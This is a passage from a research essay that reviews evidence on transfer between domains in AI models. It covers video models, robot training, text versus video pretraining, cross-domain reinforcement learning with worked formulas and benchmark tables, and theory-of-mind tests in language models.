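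Without special training, Veo 3 succeeded at least some of the time at many different tasks, such as outlining objects, removing blur, showing which things float, rolling a burrito and completing visual patterns. With ten attempts, it found a valid route through 78% of 5-by-5 mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, released a few months earlier. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes other work in which video models outlined organs in medical scans.

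With ten attempts, a model could reach 78% even if its success rate on a single attempt were only 14%. Changing the wording of the prompt moved Veo 3's score on one symmetry test by 64 percentage points. Specialised programs still did better than Veo 3 at standard tasks such as detecting edges.

Veo 3 did not work without language either. People give it written instructions, and a language model rewrites them before they reach the video model. Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that the language model solved the Sudoku puzzles. But when they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's language model at the time, it could not reliably solve the mazes from a picture. When they gave it the mazes as text, it beat Veo 3 on the small ones but did worse on 9-by-9 grids. Drawing a path step by step seems to help on the larger grids.

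Veo 3's breadth is evidence that predicting video teaches a model many visual skills, but not that those skills extend to proofs, contracts or programs. Language models have applied what they learned from text to visual tasks with the help of an encoder, so there is better evidence so far for transfer from text to vision than from video to language.

### Robots

Robot builders disagree about what kind of model to start from. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley robotics researcher who co-founded Physical Intelligence, described one approach in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. The company's π0 model starts from Gemma, a language model that Google released for others to use, and adds a vision encoder and a part that produces movements. When told to clean the kitchen, it may first write that it needs to pick up a dish and a sponge.

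Language can give such a robot knowledge that would be expensive for it to collect itself, such as what happens when someone walks on a floor with a "slippery" sign. It also lets people teach the robot by talking to it. Levine's team found that once a later version was competent enough, instructions like "put the cup in the sink" gave it information it could use to improve, which is an example of language helping by the access route.

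Other companies start from video. According to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, the robot maker 1X trains a model on internet video and then on footage from a person's point of view. A second model turns the first model's predictions of what should happen next into movements. Video is appealing because it shows details that people don't write down, such as how far to open their fingers before picking up an egg. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT hopes eventually to load a trained model onto a robot it wasn't trained on and have it work out how that robot's body moves, though MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* quotes him as calling this a "decades-out goal".

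These companies use different robots, data and tasks, so their successes don't show which starting point is better. A useful comparison would give the same robot and demonstrations to two models of similar size, one trained first on text and pictures and the other on video alone. In Tong and colleagues' navigation experiment, which comes closest, text and video both helped, but video helped more.

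### Why text has worked better so far

Video records far more of the physical world than text does, yet predicting text produced broad abilities first. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) thinks language models may have copied the results of human learning, in which case their simple learning method and humanlike abilities don't show that they learn as people do. People worked out how to think about the world and wrote down much of what they thought, so a model that imitates their writing acquires some of their thinking without having to discover it.

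The sentence "The milk smelled sour, so I had my coffee black" states an observation, a decision and the connection between them. A video of the same morning shows someone lifting a carton to their face, putting it down and drinking from a cup. A viewer who already understands milk and people can work out why the person did this, but a model that is still learning has to discover the reason.

If Levine is right, text is a bridge domain because people used it to record their reasoning, and grammar and vocabulary matter mainly because they made that possible. But copying that reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues prepared models for text, code and mathematics by training them on moving patterns that involved no human thought. Video also shows people acting for reasons, so a model would need to infer some of those reasons to predict video well enough. Veo 3's rapid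 improvement suggests that video models had not reached their limit when Levine wrote.

In the interview with Patel, Levine gives a slightly different reason. Someone trying to predict everything in a street scene could spend decades on the physics of the clouds and never get to the pedestrians. People leave the clouds out of what they write unless the clouds matter to somebody. He thinks a robot might learn better from video than a passive model does, because its task gives it a reason to ignore the clouds too.

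Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, also starts from the problem of irrelevant detail but draws a different conclusion. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he worked on predicting video for at least ten years and was surprised when prediction worked so well for text. A model can give a probability to every word in a vocabulary of, say, 32,000. But there are about 10^362,000 possible colour pictures of just 224 by 224 pixels, too many for a model to give each one a probability, and most of the differences between them don't matter.

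Models can get around the numbers by predicting one pixel at a time, as Finzi and colleagues' networks did, but they then spend most of their effort on detail that is effectively random. LeCun's solution is to predict a summary of the next frame instead of the frame itself. An encoder E summarises each frame and a predictor P tries to minimise

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

where x is the current frame and y is a later one. The encoder can leave out the flicker of leaves, which nobody could predict, and keep the position of the car. The danger is that it will leave out everything. If E gives the same summary for every frame, the error is zero and the model has learned nothing, so training needs some way to prevent this.

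LeCun objects more broadly that developers must train language models for every situation they may meet, whereas a world model could plan its way through a new one. This seems too strong. Levine points out that a language model can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet, which dictionaries use for single words, even though hardly anybody has written a recipe that way. LeCun also limits his claim to "pure" language models, which excludes those that generate many candidate answers and search for the best.

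In an essay that Fortune (2026) quotes, Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, makes a more plausible case by contrasting the structure of text with that of space and time, such as how objects respond to force. Quartz sums up this criticism by saying that today's AI can write a poem about coffee but can't pour a cup. Levine says his company's methods can already make coffee, using a model that began as a language model. But the robot also needed recordings of real movements, which supports Li's view that text leaves something out. Her argument implies that training on text helps only so much with other skills, but text could still be the best preparation for anything people can write down.

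### Whether the starting point matters in the end

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, whatever data they learned from, so the choice between training on text and training on pictures may matter less and less. Quanta Magazine explains the name through Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, text and pictures are different shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would recover that world.

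To test this, researchers take a set of pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the k others that a vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the k others that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two lists have in common:

score = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

If four of the vision model's ten nearest neighbours for a photograph of a heron are also among the language model's ten, the score for that photograph is 0.4. With about a thousand pictures and ten neighbours for each, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, although the best scores were only about 0.16.

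Han and colleagues used the same kind of score and found that agreement generally rose as they increased the share of reasoning text, but fell when they removed all other text. They suggest that code and mathematics, like pictures, have parts that fit together in definite ways.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement between vision and language models is much coarser than it first appeared. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a heron may be the other birds. In a collection of millions, they should be other herons, and there the agreement collapsed unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion. The two kinds of model therefore seem to group herons with other birds but differ on which birds herons most resemble. Koepke and colleagues also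 found that more recent language models no longer showed the rise in agreement.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes the findings of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) to suggest that part of the apparent convergence comes from chance correlations, which can arise more easily as models grow. It also raises the philosophical objection that two models could match on every picture in a test and still represent different things. If something inside a model responds to horses and also to cows on a foggy night, we can't tell from its responses alone whether it represents horses, or horses and distant cows.

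### Results that would separate the explanations

Levine, LeCun, and Huh and colleagues can all explain why text has worked well so far, so more evidence that it works will not decide between their explanations. An experiment that separates the effect of human thinking from the other advantages of text would help.

Researchers could train similar models on three versions of the same cooking videos. In the first, the cook explains what she is doing and why: "I'm adding lemon because the sauce is too sweet." In the second, annotators record only what is visible, such as "she squeezes half a lemon into the pan". The third is the silent video. The models would use an encoder that had never learned from captions, and researchers would then test them on planning problems unrelated to food.

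If text helps because it lets models copy human thought, models trained on the explanations should plan much better than models trained on the bare descriptions, even though both are text. If text helps mainly because it leaves out unpredictable detail, the descriptions should work nearly as well as the explanations, and a video model that predicts summaries should come close to both. Under the convergence hypothesis, the differences should shrink as the models grow, and their representations should come to agree on herons as well as on birds in general.

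Li's position concerns what text leaves out, so it needs a separate test. Researchers could keep adding text while holding the visual data fixed, and see whether a model's errors on tasks such as judging how a stack of plates will fall keep shrinking or level off. If they level off, and more video reduces them again, the model has learned all it can about the physical world from text.

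## Reinforcement learning in one domain, tested in others

Researchers can also keep pretraining the same and change the training that follows. They take one base model, reward it for correct answers in a single domain, such as mathematics, and then test it in other domains. If the model gets better at programming after training only on mathematics, that training must be the cause, because nothing else changed.

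A higher programming score could come from transfer, or from elicitation of skills the base model already had from training on a great deal of mathematics, code and science. The model may even have learned only to finish its answers and put them where the grading program can read them.

### How the reward changes the model

Most of these studies use a method called group relative policy optimisation. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. A program gives each answer a reward R, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and then works out its advantage:

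A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage, A, is positive and less probable if A is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The method also includes a "clip", which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round of training.

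If all 16 attempts fail, none of them is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. Over thousands of rounds this may build up to solutions the base model would almost never have written, but at the start it resembles elicitation. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this limit because the model imitates solutions someone else wrote.

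### Mathematics as the source domain

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics on four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning, and four "non-reasoning" tests of skills such as following instructions. They concluded that most of the models failed to transfer their gains in mathematics to other domains.

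The detailed results are more mixed. For 15 of the models, the paper compares the gains in each group of tests with the gains in mathematics. By this measure, 14 of the 15 improved at other reasoning, so the conclusion depends mainly on the non-reasoning tests, where all nine models trained by imitation got worse and five of the six trained by reinforcement got better.

That comparison is biased towards reinforcement learning, though. All six reinforcement-learning models started as base models, whereas seven of the nine imitation models started from versions that developers had already trained to follow instructions. One of those versions scored 80% on the instruction-following test before its mathematics training, compared with 47% for the corresponding base model, so its score could fall further.

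Huan and colleagues avoided this problem in a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The first copy learned by reinforcement. The second imitated a larger model's solutions, including the long reasoning before each answer, and the third imitated the larger model's solutions without the long reasoning. The table gives the percentage scores of the base model and the first two copies.

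| Test | Base model | Reinforcement | Imitation, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
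| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical examinations) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score. Imitation raised most of the mathematics scores nearly as much, but it lowered the scores for programming, medicine and all four non-reasoning tests.

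The researchers also measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point. They gave the trained models a riddle about the weights of "treeks", "squigs" and "goolees", then checked how the base model would have ranked each token in their answers. Only 15 tokens in the reinforcement-learning model's answer had changed rank, compared with 390 in an imitation model's answer. The 390 included many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". When asked to write a resignation email, the imitation model discussed the instructions for thousands of tokens and never wrote the email.

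The reinforcement-learning model was therefore still writing mostly what the base model would have written, which is consistent with elicitation and may explain why it lost so little. Some of the damage from imitation may have been caused by larger training steps, since its learning rate was 50 times as high, although the rates for the two methods are not directly comparable.

### Working out the Transferability Index

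Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with a Transferability Index. They first calculate the relative gain on each test:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They average these gains within each group of tests and divide by the average for mathematics:

index = 100 × average gain in the other group / average gain in mathematics

An index of 100 means the other group of tests gained as much as mathematics did, and a negative index means its scores fell. The reinforcement-learning model's relative gains in mathematics are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. Its gains in other reasoning are 35%, 37%, 511% and 7%, an average of 148%. The index for other reasoning is therefore about 84, although the paper reports 79.6. Gains on the non-reasoning tests average 52%, which gives an index of 29.

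Each index depends heavily on a single test. The 511% gain comes from ACPBench, on which the base model scored only 10.7%. Without ACPBench, the index for other reasoning falls from 84 to about 15. Without CoQA, on which the base model scored 10.0%, the index for non-reasoning tasks falls from 29 to about 5.

A low starting score can inflate the index even when the score barely changes. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning has an index of 76 for non-reasoning tasks. Its CoQA score rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, which counts as a gain of 250%. Without CoQA, the model's index is about −15.

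Another problem with dividing by the gain in mathematics is that a model can get a high index by learning little mathematics. The copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, yet it averaged 45.2% on those tests, almost the same as the 45.3% of the copy that imitated long reasoning. The paper gives the long-reasoning copy an index of 68.6, which is also that copy's ACPBench score, but the formula gives about 86, slightly higher than the index for reinforcement learning.

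Reinforcement learning raised the plain average for other reasoning, which is easier to interpret, from 30.2% to 51.0%. (The paper prints the second figure as 60.0%, which does not match its four scores.) Without ACPBench, the average rose from 36.6% to 46.2%, while imitating long reasoning raised it only to 37.5%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore seems to have improved other reasoning by about ten points, mostly in science and programming.

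### New ability or a readable answer

The trained models probably scored higher on ACPBench because they gave readable answers more often, not because they planned better. Huan and colleagues used only the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, and random guessing would beat the base model's 10.7% on any such test with fewer than ten options. The base model must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. All three trained copies scored between 65% and 70%, so each kind of training may have fixed this same problem.

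The form of an answer can greatly affect a benchmark score. On CoQA, Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-14B scored 44.1% when it answered directly and 2.6% when it reasoned at length first. Its HaluEval score similarly fell from 70.7% to 5.5%. The model had the same parameters both times, so lost knowledge can't explain the drops.

The copy that imitated long reasoning scored 2.3% on HaluEval, far below what it could have got by guessing whether each statement was true or invented. It could probably still tell the difference, but had learned to bury a short answer in a long discussion. The low score is therefore weak evidence that imitation in one domain damaged the model's ability in another.

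Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, tested the effect of form more directly. They trained a model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Every training question came in a template that told the model to reason first and then mark its answer in a certain way. An instruction-tuned version of the model scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the same template, but only 1.8% with the template its developers normally use. This 71-point drop is larger than any gain from one domain to another in these studies.

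### Sources and targets

Several teams have compared source domains. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, wrote over 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on one category of problems at a time. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems in mathematics, science, knights-and-knaves logic or a mixture of other puzzles.

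Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared mathematics with ordinary chat in *Where and What to Reward?*, also using Qwen3-4B-Base. No program can check whether a piece of advice is correct, so they used a reward model, a separate network trained on people's preferences, to score whole replies without a reference answer.

The table shows percentage scores before and after training. If a study also trained a model on the tested domain, the last column gives that model's score.

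| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After | After training on the tested domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 | – |
| | Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 | – |
| | Algebra | Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics | Code | 67.5 | 64.2 | 74.0 |
| | Mathematics | Puzzles | 9.1 | 22.4 | 62.0 |
| | Puzzles | Mathematics | 22.5 | 29.5 | 47.5 |
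| | Puzzles | Code | 67.5 | 71.4 | 74.0 |
| | Code | Mathematics | 22.5 | 19.2 | 47.5 |
| | Code | Puzzles | 9.1 | 22.6 | 62.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | Logic | 21.3 | 30.3 | 97.7 |
| | Science | Logic | 22.3 | 25.9 | 97.7 |
| | Logic | Mathematics | 36.4 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| | Science | Mathematics | 41.8 | 62.6 | 66.3 |
| | Mathematics | Science | 10.7 | 19.6 | 36.9 |
| | Puzzles | Science | 10.7 | 29.2 | 36.9 |
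| Yin and colleagues | Chat | Mathematics | 71.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| | Mathematics | Code | 58.5 | 82.9 | – |

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models improved at mathematics even when they were trained on other domains. Training on logic produced 94% of the gain in mathematics that training on mathematics itself did, and training on science produced 81%. Improvement in logic depended much more on training in logic. Training on science produced only 5% of the gain in logic that training on logic did, and training on mathematics produced 12%.

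Zhoujun Cheng and others found a similar pattern in the Guru study (2025), which covered six domains. Mathematics, code and science improved readily after training in other domains, whereas logic, simulation and reasoning about tables mostly needed training in their own domain. The domains that improved readily are common in pretraining text, which may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues guess that the same explanation applies to their results. If so, a large gain in mathematics reflects the model's pretraining more than the domain that supplied the rewards.

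The starting scores support this view. Yang and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at about 40% on MATH500 at the start of training, and their four trained models finished between 58% and 66%. Yin and colleagues measured the same base model at 71.6% without training it. The two teams prompted and tested the model differently. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore be ability that the model already had and would have shown with a different prompt. On the science test, Yang and colleagues' model started below the 25% expected from guessing and was still below it after mathematics training.

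Reinforcement learning on code raised the base model's average puzzle score in the table because a large gain on one type of puzzle outweighed a smaller loss on another. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house, the model's score rose from 0.3% to 31.2%. Code training probably just taught it to answer properly, since the instruction-tuned version scored 31.5% without any reinforcement learning. On knights and knaves, the base model's score fell from 17.9% to 13.9%.

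Training on puzzles also affected code inconsistently. After training on knights-and-knaves puzzles alone, the base model's code score fell from 67.5% to 56.1%. It rose to 71.4% only when Li and colleagues added a second set of puzzles. They suggest that the greater variety kept the model from settling into a rigid format. Puzzles improved mathematics more consistently, though one set sharply lowered the instruction-tuned model's score on a number game.

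Stojanovski and colleagues found gains in 13 of the 16 directions of transfer they tested, including 22 points in geometry after training on algorithms. Carrying out a procedure step by step is useful in both algebra and geometry, so these domains may share elements in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense. But training on games also raised algebra scores by 22 points, although the model had gained little skill at games to transfer. In a separate test on games it had not practised, its score rose only from 0% to 3.3%. The training also rewarded correct formatting, which may be part of what carried over.

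### Chat as a source

In Yin and colleagues' experiment, rewarding a model for pleasant and helpful chat replies raised its MATH500 score from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as much as training on mathematics, which raised it to 79.8%. Mathematics training had a slightly larger advantage on the harder AIME competition problems, at 14.3% compared with 11.7%. If mathematics problems were special in teaching general reasoning because they demand exact, verifiable steps, chat training should have improved the model's mathematics much less than mathematics training did.

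Chat training and mathematics training each raised the smaller model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, by 24 points, even though the mathematics problems included almost no programming. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started at 32.9%, below the smaller model's 58.5%, but reached between 85% and 90% after every kind of training. The larger model is unlikely to have been so much worse at programming, so its starting score was probably a poor measure of what it could do.

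Chat training reduced errors in reasoning as well as formatting, so better formatting does not explain all of the improvement. Yin and colleagues found that on MATH500, the base model reasoned correctly but formatted its answer badly on 1.8% of questions, and reasoned incorrectly on 26.6%. After chat training, the figures were 0.8% and 20.0%. However, the trained model may still have been using methods it had learned in pretraining.

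The small amount of training needed also suggests that it drew out skills the model already had. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the model's MATH500 score to 76.4%, achieving nearly two-thirds of the gain from 5,000 prompts. Its HumanEval score had already reached its maximum. The chat prompts covered many subjects and may have included some math or code, but 1,000 prompts are too few to teach the model much of either.

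Conversation benefited less from training in other domains. A language model judge chose between each model's replies and those of a reference model. After adjustment for length, the base model won 4.3% of these comparisons. Mathematics training raised this to 29.9%, and chat training to 61.2%. Another judge gave lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. Mathematics training can therefore help a base model become a usable assistant, but it rewards a correct final answer equally whether the explanation is clear or tedious, so it does little to teach the model to explain clearly.

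### Games revisited

AlphaZero learned games by playing against itself and acquired no wider ability. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to train models that had already learned language. One model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. A win earned 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

Some positions are easier to win from. To allow for this, the training program kept a running average b of the rewards for each role in each game:

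b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

Here α sets how slowly the average changes. If the first player earns 0.4 on average, a win as first player has an advantage of 0.6 and a loss has an advantage of −1.4. Without this adjustment, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

Training on the three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight tests, most of them in mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Training on Kuhn poker alone produced about nine-tenths of the gain from all three games, raising the average to 43.4%. Liu and colleagues found examples of habits that could help with mathematics, such as considering one case at a time and calculating expected values.

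An expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a bet has a one-quarter chance of winning 3 chips and a three-quarters chance of losing 1, its expected value is ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0. Many mathematics problems use the same calculation, so this could be genuine transfer from poker. Poker players must also consider what an opponent knows, but none of the eight tests measured theory of mind. Other researchers have tried to train it directly with false-belief questions.

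However, very different training produced similar mathematics scores. Qwen3-4B-Base began at 72–73% on MATH500 in both Yin and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues' tests. It reached 79.8% after training on mathematics, 79.2% after chat, 78.2% after the three games and 76.4% after Kuhn poker. If each domain had taught its own reasoning skills, we would expect larger differences. Instead, almost any reward seems to have drawn out what a model of this size could already do. An instruction-tuned Llama model, whose developers had already trained it to answer questions well, gained only 2.0 points on average from the games.

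Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to make the lessons from the same games more general. A model that thinks "I have the lowest card, so I should fold" has learned something about poker. One that lists the possible cases and compares their expected values has used a method that works elsewhere. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 score the reasoning and used its scores to adjust the advantage from the game:

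A_new = A_game × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The factor φ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more abstract reasoning. The term ψ runs from −1 to 1 and rewards a player whose reasoning deepens and adapts during the game.

With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024 and from 3.3% to 13.3% on AIME 2025. Each exam has only 30 questions, so each gain is three more correct answers. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, it rose from 50% to 60%. When Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL with its official code, it scored 45% on AMC 2023, lower than the base model. Liu and colleagues had reported 61.6%, so their gain on that test may depend on how researchers run the training or the test.

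In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 rewarded the model for using terms and methods common in mathematics, such as probability distributions and case analysis. The model was therefore getting some training in mathematical reasoning from a stronger model while it played, so its gains, even if reliable, are not evidence about games alone.

### Random rewards and leaked questions

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) raised a serious objection to many of these results. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but rewarded its answers at random. Its MATH500 score still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when only correct answers were rewarded. The model could not have learned mathematics from the random rewards, because they carry no information about it.

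Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to solve problems by writing a short program. It often did this even though it could not run the program, and its answers were more accurate when it wrote one. Training with random rewards made this more common. They attributed the increase partly to the training algorithm's clipping rule, which can favour behaviour that is already likely even when the rewards are random. The Llama and OLMo model families did not show similar gains.

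Shao and colleagues raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21 points by training it with random rewards. A similar rise after training on science, chat or poker therefore does not show that those domains taught the model anything useful for mathematics. Most of the cross-domain studies have this weakness, although the size of the effect may differ in Qwen3, which is newer than the model Shao and colleagues used.

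In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question, and more than half the time it completed the rest word for word. A Llama model could do this for only a few percent of the questions, and the Qwen model could not do it for a newer test, so the MATH500 questions had apparently leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. Training in any domain might therefore raise a model's score by helping it retrieve answers it had partly memorised. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards reliably improved the model, but training with random rewards did not.

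### Results that survive

Most of the evidence that training on chat, science or games teaches a model mathematics comes from Qwen models on familiar tests, so it does not support the strong form of that claim. The gains may be real and useful, but elicitation of skills the model already had explains them at least as well as transfer does. The Llama results are also discouraging. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained models on generated mathematics problems and tested them on an established mathematics test, a Qwen model gained 9.7 points and a Llama model gained 1.1.

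Their gains in algebra and geometry after training on algorithms are harder to dismiss, because their programs generated new problems whose answers the model could not have memorised. The training may still have elicited existing knowledge, since the base model had surely read about algebra, and a run with random rewards would help to measure this effect. Procedures shared across these domains remain a reasonable explanation for part of the gain.

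The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation in Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment also holds up, at least as a difference in how well the trained models performed. Both methods started from the same base model and used the same problems, so leaked questions should not have favoured one over the other. But the experiment mainly shows that reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities, which does not necessarily mean it improved them.

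The weak transfer to logic is the most reliable of these results, because leaked questions and random gains can make transfer look stronger than it is but can't easily explain why it failed here. Training on knights and knaves puzzles raised the score of Yang and colleagues' model on them from about 21% to 98%, so it could clearly learn to solve them. Training on mathematics or science left its score at 30% or less.

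Yang and colleagues also trained models on two domains in turn, which comes closer to testing for a bridge domain. Training on the target domain should teach a model the right format and draw out most of what it already knew, so any further benefit from earlier training elsewhere would be better evidence of transfer. In seven of the twelve pairings, earlier training in another domain lowered the final score. The largest benefit, 2.5 points in science after mathematics, is small enough to be chance. Starting with science lowered the final score in mathematics by 5.0 points and in logic by 7.6.

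## Theory of mind in language models

In the training studies with children, practice with the language of belief improved false-belief understanding, but practice with false beliefs did not improve language. Researchers can make a similar comparison with language models by testing whether a model acquires theory of mind from learning on text, and whether further training in theory of mind makes it better at anything else.

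### False beliefs learned from text

Sean Trott and colleagues (2023) gave people and GPT-3 short stories in which a character either knew or did not know that an object had moved. GPT-3's predictions depended on what the character knew, so a model can learn something about beliefs from text alone. GPT-3 had read far more than anyone could in a lifetime but still did worse than people, so people probably also learn about minds in other ways.

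Michal Kosinski (2024) tested later models on 40 tasks. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and Sam reads the label without looking inside. The model has to predict that Sam will expect chocolate. Each task also included stories in which the character knew the truth, and versions with the contents swapped. A model passed a task only if it got all eight of its stories right. The oldest models passed none of the tasks, while GPT-4 passed 75%, about the same share as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

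James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising when someone had said something tactless by mistake. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit to an answer.

Tomer Ullman (2023) showed that such results could be fragile. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label. The model may have learned that the character in this kind of story is usually wrong.

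Kosinski controls for this shortcut with stories about characters who know the truth, which small models often get wrong. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, report that Llama 3 8B Instruct correctly answered 87.5% of the false-belief questions about mislabelled containers, but 41% when the container was open. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that models handle such variations better when they reason before answering.

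### Harder questions about beliefs

A first-order question asks where Ben thinks the cake is, and a second-order question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is. Researchers have tried to make tests harder by adding more people to this chain. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding people often makes a question longer without making it harder.

Suppose Amy and Ben put a cake on the table. Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to the fridge. Amy's belief about where the cake is depends on the move, but her belief about where Ben thinks it is depends on the earlier event, when they put it on the table together, so a model has to track the two events separately. If Ben had stayed to watch, both beliefs would depend on the move, and "the fridge" would be the right answer no matter how many layers of belief the question had.

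You and colleagues therefore count events. For a question about k people, they take "Amy thinks", "Amy thinks Ben thinks" and so on, and find the latest event that settles each one. If these events are s₁ to s_k, then

effective order = number of different events among s₁, …, s_k

By this measure, Hi-ToM, a popular test, is much easier than its labels suggest. Its fourth-order questions have an average effective order of 2.07, and only 2.5% of them need four separate events. In 85% of them, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter question, or the object's actual location.

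HopToM is a new test by You et al. whose main questions each require as many events as people. When four recent models answered directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% on first-order questions to 20.0% on fourth-order ones. The strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. When the four models could reason at length before answering, they averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions.

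These scores do not show that models are worse than people. In a small pilot study, people got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right, though they could not reread the stories while answering.

In Gemma 4 31B, 75% of the wrong answers to fourth-order questions were correct answers to a lower-order question, as if the model had stopped partway along the chain of beliefs. You et al. then had models record only who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, and used an ordinary program to work out the nested beliefs from these records. With reasoning switched on, this raised fourth-order accuracy to 83.2%. Much of the difficulty is therefore bookkeeping, which also matters in tasks that have nothing to do with minds.

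Good predictions about beliefs may not help a model much in practice either. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the criticism that tests measure whether a model can predict another's mental state or behaviour, but not whether it adapts its own behaviour accordingly. If theory of mind leads to general competence through access, this adaptation is essential. A pupil who notices that her teacher has misunderstood her question learns nothing extra unless she rephrases it.

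### Damaging the shared machinery

Wu and colleagues looked for the parameters that theory of mind depends on. They estimated how strongly each parameter affected a model's answers to theory-of-mind questions and selected those with the largest effect, excluding the ones that mattered most for predicting ordinary web text. They then replaced each selected parameter with the average of the unselected ones in the same part of the network.

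Changing as few as 0.001% of a model's parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to lower scores on theory-of-mind tests. Llama 3 8B's average on Kosinski's stories fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, while changing randomly chosen parameters had no such effect. Most of the models Wu and colleagues altered also did worse on an exam covering many academic subjects and became less accurate at copying out a passage.

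This probably happened because the changes disrupted the models' representation of word order. Most of these models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the numbers representing a token by an angle that depends on the token's position. This lets the attention layers account for the distance between tokens. Jamba, a model without this encoding, showed no damage, and its average rose slightly from 61.8% to 63.4%.

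Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says in a Stevens Institute of Technology press release that models form internal "beliefs" and make social inferences using patterns that track the positions of words. That may be true, but a model needs the same patterns to understand any story. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false-belief questions about containers fell only from 68.5% to 67.0%, while accuracy on similar stories in which the character knew the truth fell from 94.5% to 69.0%.

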